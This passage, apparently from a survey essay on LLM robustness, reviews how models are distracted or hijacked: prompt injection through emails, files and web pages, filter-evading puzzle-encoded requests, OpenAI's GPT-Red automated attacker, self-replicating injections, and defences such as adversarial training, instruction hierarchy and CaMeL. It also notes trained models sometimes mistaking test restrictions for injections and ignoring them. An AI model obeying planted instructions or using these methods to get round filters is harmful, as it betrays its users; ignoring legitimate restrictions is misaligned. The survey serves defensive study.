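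Other tests suggest that ambiguity is not the whole explanation. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), each problem starts as a graph showing which quantities depend on which. A program then adds quantities that the answer doesn't depend on, so they are irrelevant by construction. Accuracy still fell as the program added more of them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage cut average accuracy from 58.7% to about 46%, and 37 of the models did worse. Models also tended to rate the altered problems as easier. Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that they don't end up in training data, which makes it hard for others to check the passages for ambiguity.

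Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, studied how the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B solves word problems. By layer 22 the model has dropped names and other story details, by layer 36 it has chosen the operations, and by layer 40 it has filled in the numbers. The later layers compute the answer. An irrelevant clause corrupts the choice of operations through a small set of attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text). Strengthening the heads that counteract this error corrected about half of the failures, and switching them off made the model fail on problems it normally solves.

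The choice between "reasoning" and "pattern matching" therefore seems too simple. Llama follows an orderly procedure, but one step is easily disrupted. This supports the claim that models are sensitive to surface detail, but it is weaker evidence that the sensitivity is permanent, because adjusting a single number fixed half of the failures.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Even a model that can solve every mathematics problem could still obey the wrong person, because it receives instructions and data through the same channel. Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers could make them run a command by typing it into a web form. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command separately from the form's contents, so that the database never runs the contents as a command. A language model has no separate input for commands. The developer's rules, the user's request and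 a stranger's email all become tokens in one sequence and pass through the same layers.

Developers put special marker tokens around each part of a language model's input, and their software can stop outsiders from inserting those markers. The model therefore has good evidence of where an email begins and ends. But it learned from examples how much authority to give the text inside, and it only tends to apply what it learned. Nothing in its design enforces this for every input, as an ordinary program can do with a rule about authority.

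Complete separation would also make models less useful. If a user writes "do what Anna asks in her email", the email rightly becomes a source of instructions. Whether the model should follow a sentence then depends on what the user meant as well as where the sentence appears, and the model has to work out the user's meaning from the text.

The single stream explains why training a model against planted instructions can't guarantee that it will ignore them, but not how often those instructions succeed. The argument also applies only to the model. Software around it can still block a payment that the model requests, for example.

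### A decade of work on images

Rando and colleagues base their pessimism on the field's record. The problem was unusually clear for image classifiers, because it was easy to define which changes were allowed and when an attack had succeeded. After a decade of work, even this toy problem remains largely unsolved, and many evaluations of defences still lack rigour.

They argue that language models make the problem harder to define, solve and evaluate. There is no exact formula for harmfulness, so an automatic search has no exact quantity to maximise. In 2025, when they wrote, people working by hand still found worse failures than automated methods did, so developers could not automatically generate the strongest attacks to train against. Evaluations that rely on automatic judges can also mislead. In the extreme case, a defence could run the same judge internally and block everything it flags,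 which would earn a perfect safety score even if harmful answers that the judge missed still got through.

Rando and colleagues' argument from the poor record so far is a good reason to distrust claims that a defence works, but a much weaker reason to believe that none ever will. They mention a contrary opinion that preventing jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than protecting a classifier, because a model only has to avoid certain behaviour in all circumstances, while a classifier must still be able to give every label when it is correct. They also recommend work on narrow, formal problems where researchers can measure progress, which would make little sense if they thought progress impossible.

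### Theorems about what no defence can exclude

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain conditions, if a model has any probability of behaving badly, some prompt will bring that behaviour out. In simplified form, they treat the model as a mixture of two text generators:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the share of the bad one, which training may have made tiny. Each sentence of the prompt is evidence about which generator is at work. If a sentence is typically e^β times as likely under P₋ as under P₊, the odds in favour of P₋ after n sentences are roughly

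α/(1 − α) × e^(βn).

The bad generator, P₋, dominates once the number of sentences in the prompt, n, exceeds ln((1 − α)/α)/β. With β = 1, that takes 14 sentences if α is one in a million and 28 if α is one in a trillion, so making the bad generator a million times rarer only doubles the length of the prompt needed.

The proof assumes that α is above zero, that P₋ stays distinguishable from P₊ however long the prompt becomes, and that the attacker can write a long enough prompt. Deployed models plausibly meet some of these conditions. They give every token some probability, although the surrounding software often discards the least likely ones, and many accept very long prompts. The assumption that P₋ and P₊ stay distinguishable is doubtful. A well-trained model might treat a long run of suspicious text as a reason to refuse, and further sentences would then stop helping the attacker. The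 theorem also covers only a model on its own, without filters or limits on the number of attempts.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that screen prompts before the model reads them. They prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient filter of this kind works. This is because an attacker can hide a harmful request inside a puzzle that takes a certain amount of computing to solve. A filter with less computing time than the model can't solve the puzzle or distinguish it from a harmless prompt of the same form, but the model can solve it and answer the request.

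Real filters often do use much less computing than the models they protect, because developers want them to be cheap and fast. But the theorem proves only that vulnerable models exist, not that any particular deployed model is vulnerable. The attack works only if the model can solve the puzzle and doesn't refuse to, and if the filter lets through harmless prompts of the same form. A developer could reject all prompts that the filter can't read, which would affect few ordinary users. Developers could also check the model's answers, although Ball and colleagues describe a setting in which that is computationally intractable.

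A more general claim comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks*, who argue that no network can be both highly accurate and highly robust. They treat the network's loss, suitably scaled, like a wave function in quantum mechanics and derive

σₓσₚ ≥ 1/2,

where σₓ is the spread of the loss across inputs and σₚ reflects how sharply it changes. The same inequality holds for a very wide class of mathematical functions, so it can't by itself show that accuracy makes a network fragile. That link rests on an analogy and on experiments. As image networks became more accurate during training, their accuracy under attack fell. In a small language model, tiny computed changes to the numbers that represent tokens reduced accuracy to chance on several tests, while random changes of the same size did much less damage. Nobody could type such changes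 into a prompt, however.

### People make similar mistakes

Irrelevant information can mislead people too, although those who argue that models rely on surface patterns often assume that people would do better. An early test of this weakness in models, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), cites psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children and even adults worse at solving problems. *Word problems*, a review of research on school mathematics, reports that extra information lowers students' accuracy because they believe they should use every number. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that language models do much the same.

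The evidence about people is mixed, though. *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* reports that irrelevant numbers did not make problems significantly harder for pupils in grades 3 to 6. In Jia and Liang's experiment, distracting sentences lowered people's scores far less than the reading systems' scores.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared 142 people with 46 language models on questions about everyday situations. If the soup is on the stove and someone turns the stove on, people and models correctly predict that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table, both often miss that it gets colder. People averaged 71%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. A second group of participants tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again, so inattention doesn't explain the errors. Studdiford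 and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both people and models.

If that is right, an answer that changes when the input changes slightly is poor evidence that a system doesn't reason at all. This fragility is still a security problem, because an attacker can try thousands of inputs on a copy of a model and then use the best one against everyone who relies on it. The same approach is harder to use on people, who differ from one another and may become suspicious after the first few attempts.

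Another reply is that a failure rate above zero can still be low enough. Rando and colleagues mention the view that layers of imperfect defences may be sufficient. Suppose a planted instruction works once in 10,000 independent tries, and a mail service blocks each sender after 20 tries. One sender then has about a 0.2% chance of success, which may be acceptable, but an attacker with 1,000 addresses has about an 86% chance.

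Encryption also carries a small risk, since an attacker might guess the key. But users can calculate how unlikely a lucky guess is from the key's length, and they can choose a longer key. Rando and colleagues point out that existing defences for language models allow no such calculation. Developers have to rely on measured failure rates, which cover only attacks already tried.

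## The view that training, scale and longer reasoning make models robust

Measured failure rates are also the best evidence for the opposing view, because some of them have fallen a long way. In 2023 Zou and colleagues' suffix attack succeeded on 99 of 100 requests to a small chat model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on 0.05% of direct attacks. The tests are too different to compare directly, but researchers who think models can learn robustness attribute the progress to training on attacks, to larger models that learn more from that training, and to longer reasoning that helps models apply what they have learned. The theorems about what no defence can exclude are compatible with this view, which requires only that failures become rare and keep getting rarer as developers put more resources into preventing them.

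### Training as a contest

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against it so that it learns to withstand them. Ordinary training looks for the model f with the lowest average loss over many examples, each with an input x and a correct answer y. Adversarial training lets an attacker alter each input first. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, give the standard formula, which in words is:

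minimise over f the average of [the maximum over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y)].

T is the set of changes the attacker may make without altering the correct answer, and t is one of them. The attacker chooses the t that raises the loss L the most, and the developer adjusts the model to lower that loss.

In the invented film review, the classifier gave "positive" a probability of 90% for the original text and 40% after the worst word swap, so its losses were 0.11 and 0.92. Suppose a second classifier gives 85% and 75%, with losses of 0.16 and 0.29. The first classifier has the lower loss on the original text, which ordinary training minimizes, but the second has the lower loss after the worst swap, which adversarial training minimizes.

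Nobody can compute the true worst case for long texts, so developers use the most damaging changes that an attack finds. In FAR.AI's *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, Howe, Zajac and colleagues (2024) did this in rounds, starting with a classifier trained on 2,000 ordinary examples. In each round they attacked the classifier, added 200 adversarial examples with the correct labels to the training set, and trained it again. After ten rounds the set contained as many adversarial examples as ordinary ones, and some experiments continued for 30 rounds.

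Zaremba and colleagues see two drawbacks in adversarial training, which takes a lot of computing power and requires the developer to know T in advance. For image classifiers, T is easy to define, and large amounts of computing power have brought progress. They cite a classifier with about a billion parameters that labels 83.9% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 71% when an attacker may shift every pixel by up to 4 steps on a scale of 255. Developers of chat models train against the attacks they know about, and attackers then look for others.

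### What size adds

Howe and colleagues tested whether size alone makes models harder to attack. They used Pythia, a family of open models that share the same training data and procedure, which allows a cleaner comparison than Tan and colleagues' three models from different developers. They turned the Pythia models into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, each trained to make a simple two-way decision, such as whether an email is spam. The attacker added ten tokens to the end of the text, chosen either at random or with Zou and colleagues' gradient-guided search. The attack success rate was the share of correctly classified texts that the model misclassified after the attack.

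Without adversarial training, larger models tended to be somewhat more robust, but the trend was weak enough that a larger model could easily be less robust than a smaller one. Starting from a slightly different stage of pretraining, or using different random settings, could affect robustness as much as a tenfold increase in size.

The trend became much clearer with adversarial training, which the team ran on models of up to 909 million parameters. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become robust and ended up more robust. But a small model with adversarial training withstood attacks better than a large one without it. When compute was limited, training a smaller model for more rounds was sometimes the better choice. Eight rounds on a model with 17.6 million parameters gave better results than four rounds on one with 44.7 million, and used slightly less compute.

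Howe and colleagues also tested attacks that were not used in training. Models trained against a short gradient-guided search did much better against a search three times as long than models without that training, which the longer search broke almost every time. In a harder test, models were trained only against random suffixes and then attacked with the gradient-guided search. The attack success rate fell below 25% after four rounds of training for models with more than 100 million parameters, but was still near 70% after ten rounds for the best of the smaller models.

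The larger models had apparently learned something more general than how to resist random suffixes. This is encouraging because today's leading models are far larger. But both attacks added the same number of tokens in the same place. Jia and Liang's retrained reading system also seemed robust until they moved the distracting sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start.

### Ranking instructions by source

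Training can also address the problem that commands and data reach the model in one stream. Developers train models to rank instructions by source, usually with the system prompt first, the user second, and text from emails, web pages and other tool results last. The training examples contain conflicts between these sources, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranking one. OpenAI used such a method, which it calls the instruction hierarchy, in GPT-4o mini (The Verge, *OpenAI’s latest model will block the ‘ignore all previous instructions’ loophole*, 2024).

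This can be a form of adversarial training. The change t inserts an instruction from someone without the authority to give it, and the correct answer y is what the model should have done without the insertion. The model doesn't have to recognise an attack by its wording, so the method could work against planted instructions that look nothing like those in training. But the ranking is still a learned tendency, so a model may mistake a planted instruction for the user's own.

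### More time to reason

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested a way to improve robustness that doesn't require developers to know the attack in advance. They varied inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers. In reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, more compute mainly means a longer chain of thought. The team did no adversarial training for the tasks in the study and gave the models no information about the attacks.

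Many of the tests used arithmetic, where it is easy to check whether an attack has worked. The attacker controlled one part of the prompt, which the model was told to ignore, and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One method, the many-shot attack, fills the prompt with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. Longer attacks worked better, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. The results were similar when a second language model designed the attacks and revised them after each failure, for up to 25 attempts.

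The fall was not always steady. When the attacker tried to make the model output seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at the lowest levels of reasoning, worked better with a little more, and became less effective again as reasoning increased further. The team's explanation is that a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern, and more to recognise that it shouldn't follow it.

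In a test closer to an agent's work, the model answered a factual question using a web page that contained planted instructions to output a particular word. With enough reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings. The models also became more robust to 35 known jailbreaks, even when each request was scored on the average of its worst 10% of replies.

Results were less clear for realistic harmful requests. An attacking model could rewrite a request in any way that might still produce useful information, and it consistently succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scoring. If the attacker removed the harmful purpose from a request, the answer might be harmless general information, but the automatic judge could still count it as a success because it was relevant to the original request. This is plausible,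 and Nguyen and colleagues found similar problems with judges. It also means that longer reasoning can't resolve ambiguity in the rules themselves.

Attackers with white-box access could also add artificial tokens, which are arbitrary rows of numbers that match no real token, and use gradients to improve them. Longer reasoning helped in nearly all tasks, but the attack still often worked with enough artificial tokens. A user of an ordinary chat service can't add these tokens. A more practical attack tried to make the model reason less. It worked considerably better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, and developers could watch for unusually short reasoning.

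The team also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. The attackers didn't know which level they faced, and they continued at each level until they had 20 successful prompts. The team then tried those prompts at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Success rate of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
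| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

With so few successes at each level, differences of a few successful attempts mean little. The difference between the lowest and highest levels is larger, but people still succeeded about once in 23 attempts at the highest level. Longer reasoning roughly halved their success rate, whereas in many of the arithmetic tests it reduced the success rate almost to zero.

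Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a safe response. The model must separate the parts of its prompt, so that it can tell instructions from data and rank the instructions. There must be rules about what it may do, it must know those rules, and it must apply them correctly to unusual cases. They say their study shows reasoning helps only with applying the rules. A model that has never learned to treat an email as data may reason at length about how to carry out the email's instructions.

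Longer reasoning may add to adversarial training rather than replace it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning improves robustness more in models that are already fairly robust, and that model size doesn't explain the pattern. The paper hypothesises that reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, so even a little training on attacked data should make later reasoning more effective.

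*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also become more robust with longer reasoning, but only if the chain of thought is hidden from the attacker. When it was visible, longer reasoning consistently made them less robust. A longer chain contains more text in which forbidden material might appear, even if the final answer is a refusal. An agent's developer might therefore need to hide the reasoning as well as extend it.

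### Many models against the same attacks

Most of these experiments cover only a few models, but *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 popular ones. The team, which included researchers from the security company Lakera and the UK AI Security Institute, built a benchmark called b3 from 194,331 different attacks collected through an online game.

The benchmark freezes an agent at one step instead of running the complete agent. It reconstructs everything the model would receive at that moment, inserts the attack and scores the output. In one example, a coding assistant reads a file of project rules in which an attacker has planted an instruction. The attack succeeds if the assistant adds a malicious software package or plans to do so. The benchmark has ten such situations, each in three versions. The first has few security instructions, the second has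 more of them and often more ordinary data, and in the third the same model judges the result. Freezing the agent gives every model exactly the same task, but it leaves out protections elsewhere in the agent's software.

Bazinska and colleagues found that better reasoning improved security, while model size did not correlate with it. The finding about reasoning extends Zaremba and colleagues' results beyond two OpenAI models and to human-written attacks. The finding about size fits the Pythia results for models without adversarial training. It is also consistent with the finding that larger models learn more from such training, because the 31 models tested probably had very different amounts of it, which could hide any benefit from size.

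The game's players adapted their attacks to the situations in the benchmark, but the team compared the models using a fixed set of those attacks. A model that scored well might do worse against an attacker who kept adjusting to its replies.

### An attacker trained by self-play

Training against strong attacks requires a good supply of them. Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that people still found worse failures than automatic methods did, which limited what adversarial training could achieve. OpenAI's answer, published in July 2026, is GPT-Red, a language model trained to attack other language models. It sends a prompt, reads the result and tries again, as the attacker in PAIR does, but unlike that attacker it was trained extensively for the task. This training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs after a model's initial training on text.

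GPT-Red is trained through self-play, learning at the same time as a varied group of defending models. Each scenario specifies what GPT-Red may control, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red is rewarded when its attack succeeds. The defenders are rewarded when they resist the attack and complete the user's task, so they gain nothing by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. This is the same contest as in adversarial training, except that the attacker also learns.

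OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. It had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red to train its main models since GPT-5.3. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a related system that looked for weaknesses in the company's browser agent. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use it.

To test GPT-Red outside its training scenarios, OpenAI recreated indirect prompt injection tasks from an earlier competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. In another test, it practised on a simulated copy of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and then attacked the real one. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100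 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. These results greatly weaken Rando and colleagues' objection about the supply of attacks, at least for prompt injection.

The trained models improved a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection test as the company's best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red had found a new class of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, and its success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol is below 10%. That is still much higher than the 0.05% for GPT-Red's direct attacks overall, so a model with a low average failure rate can be much more vulnerable to a particular class of attack.

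OpenAI also says that its latest models have saturated commonly used robustness tests: their scores are so close to the maximum that the tests can hardly distinguish good models from better ones. The company reports scores above 97% on several tests of indirect attacks through developer tools and web browsing. The remaining failures can still matter to users.

A model can look more robust just because it refuses more requests or has become worse at using tools. OpenAI checked for this with general capability tests and tasks designed to reveal unnecessary refusals, and found no loss of ordinary abilities. If that result holds in everyday use, it is important evidence for the view, because the supposed trade-off between accuracy and robustness is one argument that the weakness is permanent.

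### What the GPT-6 Sol figures measure

OpenAI published safety results for its next models in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October 2026. News reports often summarise GPT-6 Sol's scores as 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. According to Bao (鲍, 2026), in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, the 99.99% is from a test of the instruction hierarchy. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes this as a test of whether the model keeps to its system-level instructions when other text conflicts with them. The 97.13% is from a separate test of instructions planted in outside material. Both scores measure how well the model avoids harm, not how often it answers questions correctly.

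The scores correspond to failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%, or about one attack in 10,000 and one in 35. At the second rate, an attacker with 24 independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The previous generation showed a similar gap. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, in results that OpenAI added in August to the model family's safety report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

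| Model | Failures on indirect attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% |

Within the GPT-5.6 family, the fast and inexpensive Luna did slightly better than the flagship Sol, while in GPT-6 Sol did better. GPT-6 Luna also has a higher failure rate than GPT-5.6 Luna. It may not be less robust, since OpenAI may have used stronger attacks in October, but it is hard to see steady progress against indirect attacks from these figures alone. Progress against jailbreaks is clearer. Bao reports that both GPT-6 models resisted attacks spread over several turns of conversation better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, however many attempts the attacker had.

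The same results show a possible drawback of training models to be suspicious. In tests of whether models respect warnings and restrictions, OpenAI noticed that they sometimes mistook the test's obstacles for prompt injection. A deployed agent that makes this mistake might ignore a legitimate restriction.

### Attackers the model has not met

Bao also reports that OpenAI used its GPT-Red method in the GPT-6 injection tests, so the company tested its models with the same kind of attacker it had trained them with. Critics can reasonably object that the models may have learned to resist GPT-Red in particular, and that a different attacker would succeed more often.

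Adversarial training aims to lower the loss under the worst change in T, but the developer can lower it only for the changes that the attacker finds. If the attacker misses a whole class of changes, the measured loss can fall to almost zero while the true maximum stays high. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* says that past automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work.

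Testing with only one group of attackers can be misleading, as OpenAI's own comparison shows. The human attackers failed in 87% of the scenarios, which might have suggested that GPT-5.1 was fairly robust, but GPT-Red failed in only 16%. A stronger successor to GPT-Red, which OpenAI intends to build, could likewise expose weaknesses in GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.

Supporters of the view can reply that GPT-Red trained against many different defenders in many settings, and that its attacks also worked in scenarios and on agents that were not part of its training. A model that resists such a varied attacker has probably learned more than how to resist a list of known attacks. Similarly, training the larger Pythia models on random suffixes helped them resist a gradient-guided search. High scores on other robustness tests also suggest that the improvement isn't limited to GPT-Red's attacks, although many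 of those tests use attacks that people wrote before the newest models existed.

GPT-Red also continues to find new kinds of attack. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found planted instructions that make agents copy the instructions into their own emails and files, spreading them like a computer worm (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI saw this only in simulations and plans to train future models against it. The discovery came after several generations of training against automated attackers, so that training had evidently not covered every important kind of attack.

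The most useful evidence on this objection comes from attackers who played no part in a model's training. In the 6,000 attempts that Willison discussed, people emailed an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. However, the agent had explicit instructions never to reveal credentials because of an email, and the attackers had a single goal, so the result may not carry over to an agent with broader duties. Willison still advised against using such agents where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

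## The view that tool-assisted agents are more resilient

Training and longer reasoning are meant to make the model itself more reliable, while tools can reduce how much depends on the model. An agent can use a code interpreter for arithmetic, check its answer against a document, and run inside software that blocks a payment regardless of the model's output. Supporters of tools expect an agent to be more resilient than the same model working alone, and they give four arguments for this.

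| Argument | What it protects | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact computation: an interpreter does the calculating | The right answer | The model translates the question correctly |
| Outside checks: tests, error messages and documents expose mistakes | The right answer | The tools return correct results, and the check doesn't repeat the model's mistake |
| Narrow channel: many wordings lead to the same tool call | The right answer | The model picks the same, correct call for each wording |
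| Enforced limits: software fixes the plan and permissions in advance | Avoidance of harm | The policy covers every harmful case, and the request itself is trustworthy |

Giving an agent a calculator does not stop it from following instructions that an attacker planted in an email, and an agent blocked from paying strangers may still make arithmetic errors.

### Exact computation

Suppose a shop has 7 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 5 pens. A model that reasons in words multiplies 7 by 12, subtracts 5 and answers 79. A model with a code interpreter writes a short program for the same calculation, and the interpreter runs it. The program has little advantage with numbers this small. But if each box holds 123,457 pens, the same program gives 864,194 just as reliably, while a model calculating in words has to carry digits through a long multiplication and may make a mistake.

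*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) surveys research on numerical errors. Leading models solve more than 95% of the school math problems in GSM8K but still make mistakes when adding large whole numbers. Ni attributes this partly to tokenizers, which split numbers into pieces that don't reflect their value, and partly to the way models keep track of each digit's position. Procedures that work for short numbers often fail on numbers longer than those in the training data.

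*PAL: Program-aided Language Models* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) popularized the idea of leaving calculation to an interpreter. The researchers gave OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on computer code, a few example problems solved by short programs. Codex then wrote programs for new problems, and a Python interpreter ran them. This method solved 72.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 65.6% when Codex reasoned in words.

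About half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8. Gao and colleagues therefore made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each problem with a random whole number of up to seven digits. Accuracy with programs fell to about 61%, which they report as a relative drop of 14.3%. Accuracy with reasoning in words fell to 20.1%, a relative drop of almost 70%. (Their table of results gives 23.1%, which would make the drop about 65%.)

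The interpreter accounts for most of the benefit. When Codex had to write a program and also predict its output, it solved only 23.2% of the original GSM8K problems. The team also compared the written reasoning for small-number and large-number versions of 25 problems and found it nearly identical in 16 cases, so the main difficulty was arithmetic. Current reasoning models can work through a long multiplication digit by digit, so they probably gain less from an interpreter than Codex did.

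GSM-Hard is a somewhat artificial test, because replacing a number with a random one can make a problem absurd, such as a shop with 84 pens giving away three million of them. Mirzadeh and colleagues designed their later templates to avoid this.

A larger limitation is that an interpreter does not check whether a program answers the right question. If a model wrongly subtracts the five small kiwis in the kiwi problem, its program will do the same, and the interpreter will return the wrong answer, 185. Translating a problem into code can also be fragile. When Gao and colleagues replaced the meaningful variable names in their worked examples with single letters, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for reasoning in words. The names make no difference to the interpreter, but they evidently helped the model write correct programs.

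Exact computation should therefore help with altered questions only to the extent that the alteration causes calculation errors. For instance, it could prevent the addition mistakes that Ivanova and colleagues expect Phi-3.5-mini to make when a problem uses larger numbers.

### Outside checks

A tool can also help after the model has reached an answer. *Advancing Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes running generated code to verify the steps of an argument. In the pens problem, the code could add back the 5 pens the shop gave away and check whether the total is divisible by 7. The correct answer, 864,194, passes. If the model gets one digit wrong and writes 864,184, the test fails and the model can try again. A search might also find a document that contradicts an answer the model gave because the question was misleading.

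The simplest check on an agent's output is an error message. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) introduces a programming language for agents that no model had seen in training. The accompanying software prompts a model for a program and sends back any error message until the syntax is valid. In one example, GPT-5.2 needed three attempts to write a program for factorials. A program that computed something else would also have passed this check, so the paper's more complex examples also run the program on test cases.

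Some checkers can identify more precisely what went wrong. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan against formal rules before any tool runs. One rule for a computer security team forbids cutting a machine off from the network without approval. If a plan leaves out the approval, the checker returns a sequence of steps that breaks the rule, and the model uses it to repair the plan. The checker caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers had written to break such rules.

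The benefit of a check depends on how many mistakes it finds and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 altered questions correctly. A check flags 15 of the 20 wrong answers, and the model corrects 12 of them. The check also flags 4 right answers, and the model changes 2 of those to wrong answers. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. A check with many false alarms could easily lower accuracy instead.

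The check must also be independent of the mistake. A model that misreads the pens question and adds 5 instead of subtracting will answer 89. If it writes its own test from the same misreading, it will subtract 5, find that 84 divides by 7, and accept the answer. A test written by someone else, or a document from a reliable source, is more useful because it is less likely to contain the same error. These examples explain how checks can help, but not how many wrong answers to altered questions they would correct.

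### A narrow channel

People can ask for the same thing in thousands of ways, but a tool may accept only a few kinds of request. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of a customer service chatbot with three possible actions: fetching a link to the customer's last order, referring the customer to the password settings, and referring the customer to the settings for payment details. "I forgot my password", "cant log in, need new pasword" and a long, polite letter should all lead to the password settings, and once the chatbot has chosen that action, the wording of the request has no further effect.

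Let c(x) be the tool call the model chooses for wording x, and let g be the rest of the process. The result is g(c(x)), so two wordings x and x′ give the same result if c(x) = c(x′). This holds only if g is fixed and doesn't use the original wording. If the model rereads the customer's message before writing the final reply, the wording can still affect that reply.

Ordinary software can narrow the channel a little further. For instance, a programmer can write the same function call with its arguments in order or labelled by name, and Nikolaou and colleagues convert both to a single form before they check a plan.

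However, a narrow channel only helps if the model chooses the right call. A customer who writes "my card details won't let me log in" might be sent to the payment settings, because the software carries out a wrong call as reliably as a right one. The argument is also weaker for tools that accept free text, since two wordings of a question can produce different search queries, which return different pages and possibly different answers. The argument therefore applies best to tools with a short list of options or strictly defined fields, such as dates and account numbers.

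### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

A correct program or a well-chosen tool call can still do damage if an attacker decided what it should do. Enforced limits are meant to prevent this. The software around a model can keep instructions and data apart even if the model can't.

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed this idea into CaMeL (2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the system using the example of a user who wants the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

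1. Plan. The privileged model sees the request but not the email. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python that gets the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. Run. A custom interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the email under a name, and the privileged model never sees the contents.
3. Read. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an email address, which the interpreter also stores.
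4. Label. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. The address came from an email, so the interpreter labels it as untrusted.
5. Check. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a policy to the labels. If the user already trusts the address, it sends the message. Otherwise it can refuse or ask the user.

If the email contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the instruction has no effect, because the program never forwards anything. The attacker may still trick the quarantined model into returning a different address. Willison's original proposal had no defence against this, and CaMeL adds the labels and the policy to catch it.

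Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL treats the user's request, the developer's instructions and the output of some tools as trusted. Someone also has to write and maintain its policies. Willison worries that ordinary users will find this difficult, and that people who have to approve many actions will start approving everything.

### Security and usefulness in CaMeL's tests

The main test of CaMeL is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary office, banking, chat and travel tasks and a set of planted instructions. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the original evaluation and performed comparably on the tasks. Later reruns confirm the security result but suggest that CaMeL reduces usefulness much more than the original evaluation found.

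*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a run of CaMeL's released code on the whole benchmark. Nikolaou and colleagues ran the ordinary tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each on GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, with CaMeL's policies on and off. The table combines their results for the two models and counts only completed runs.

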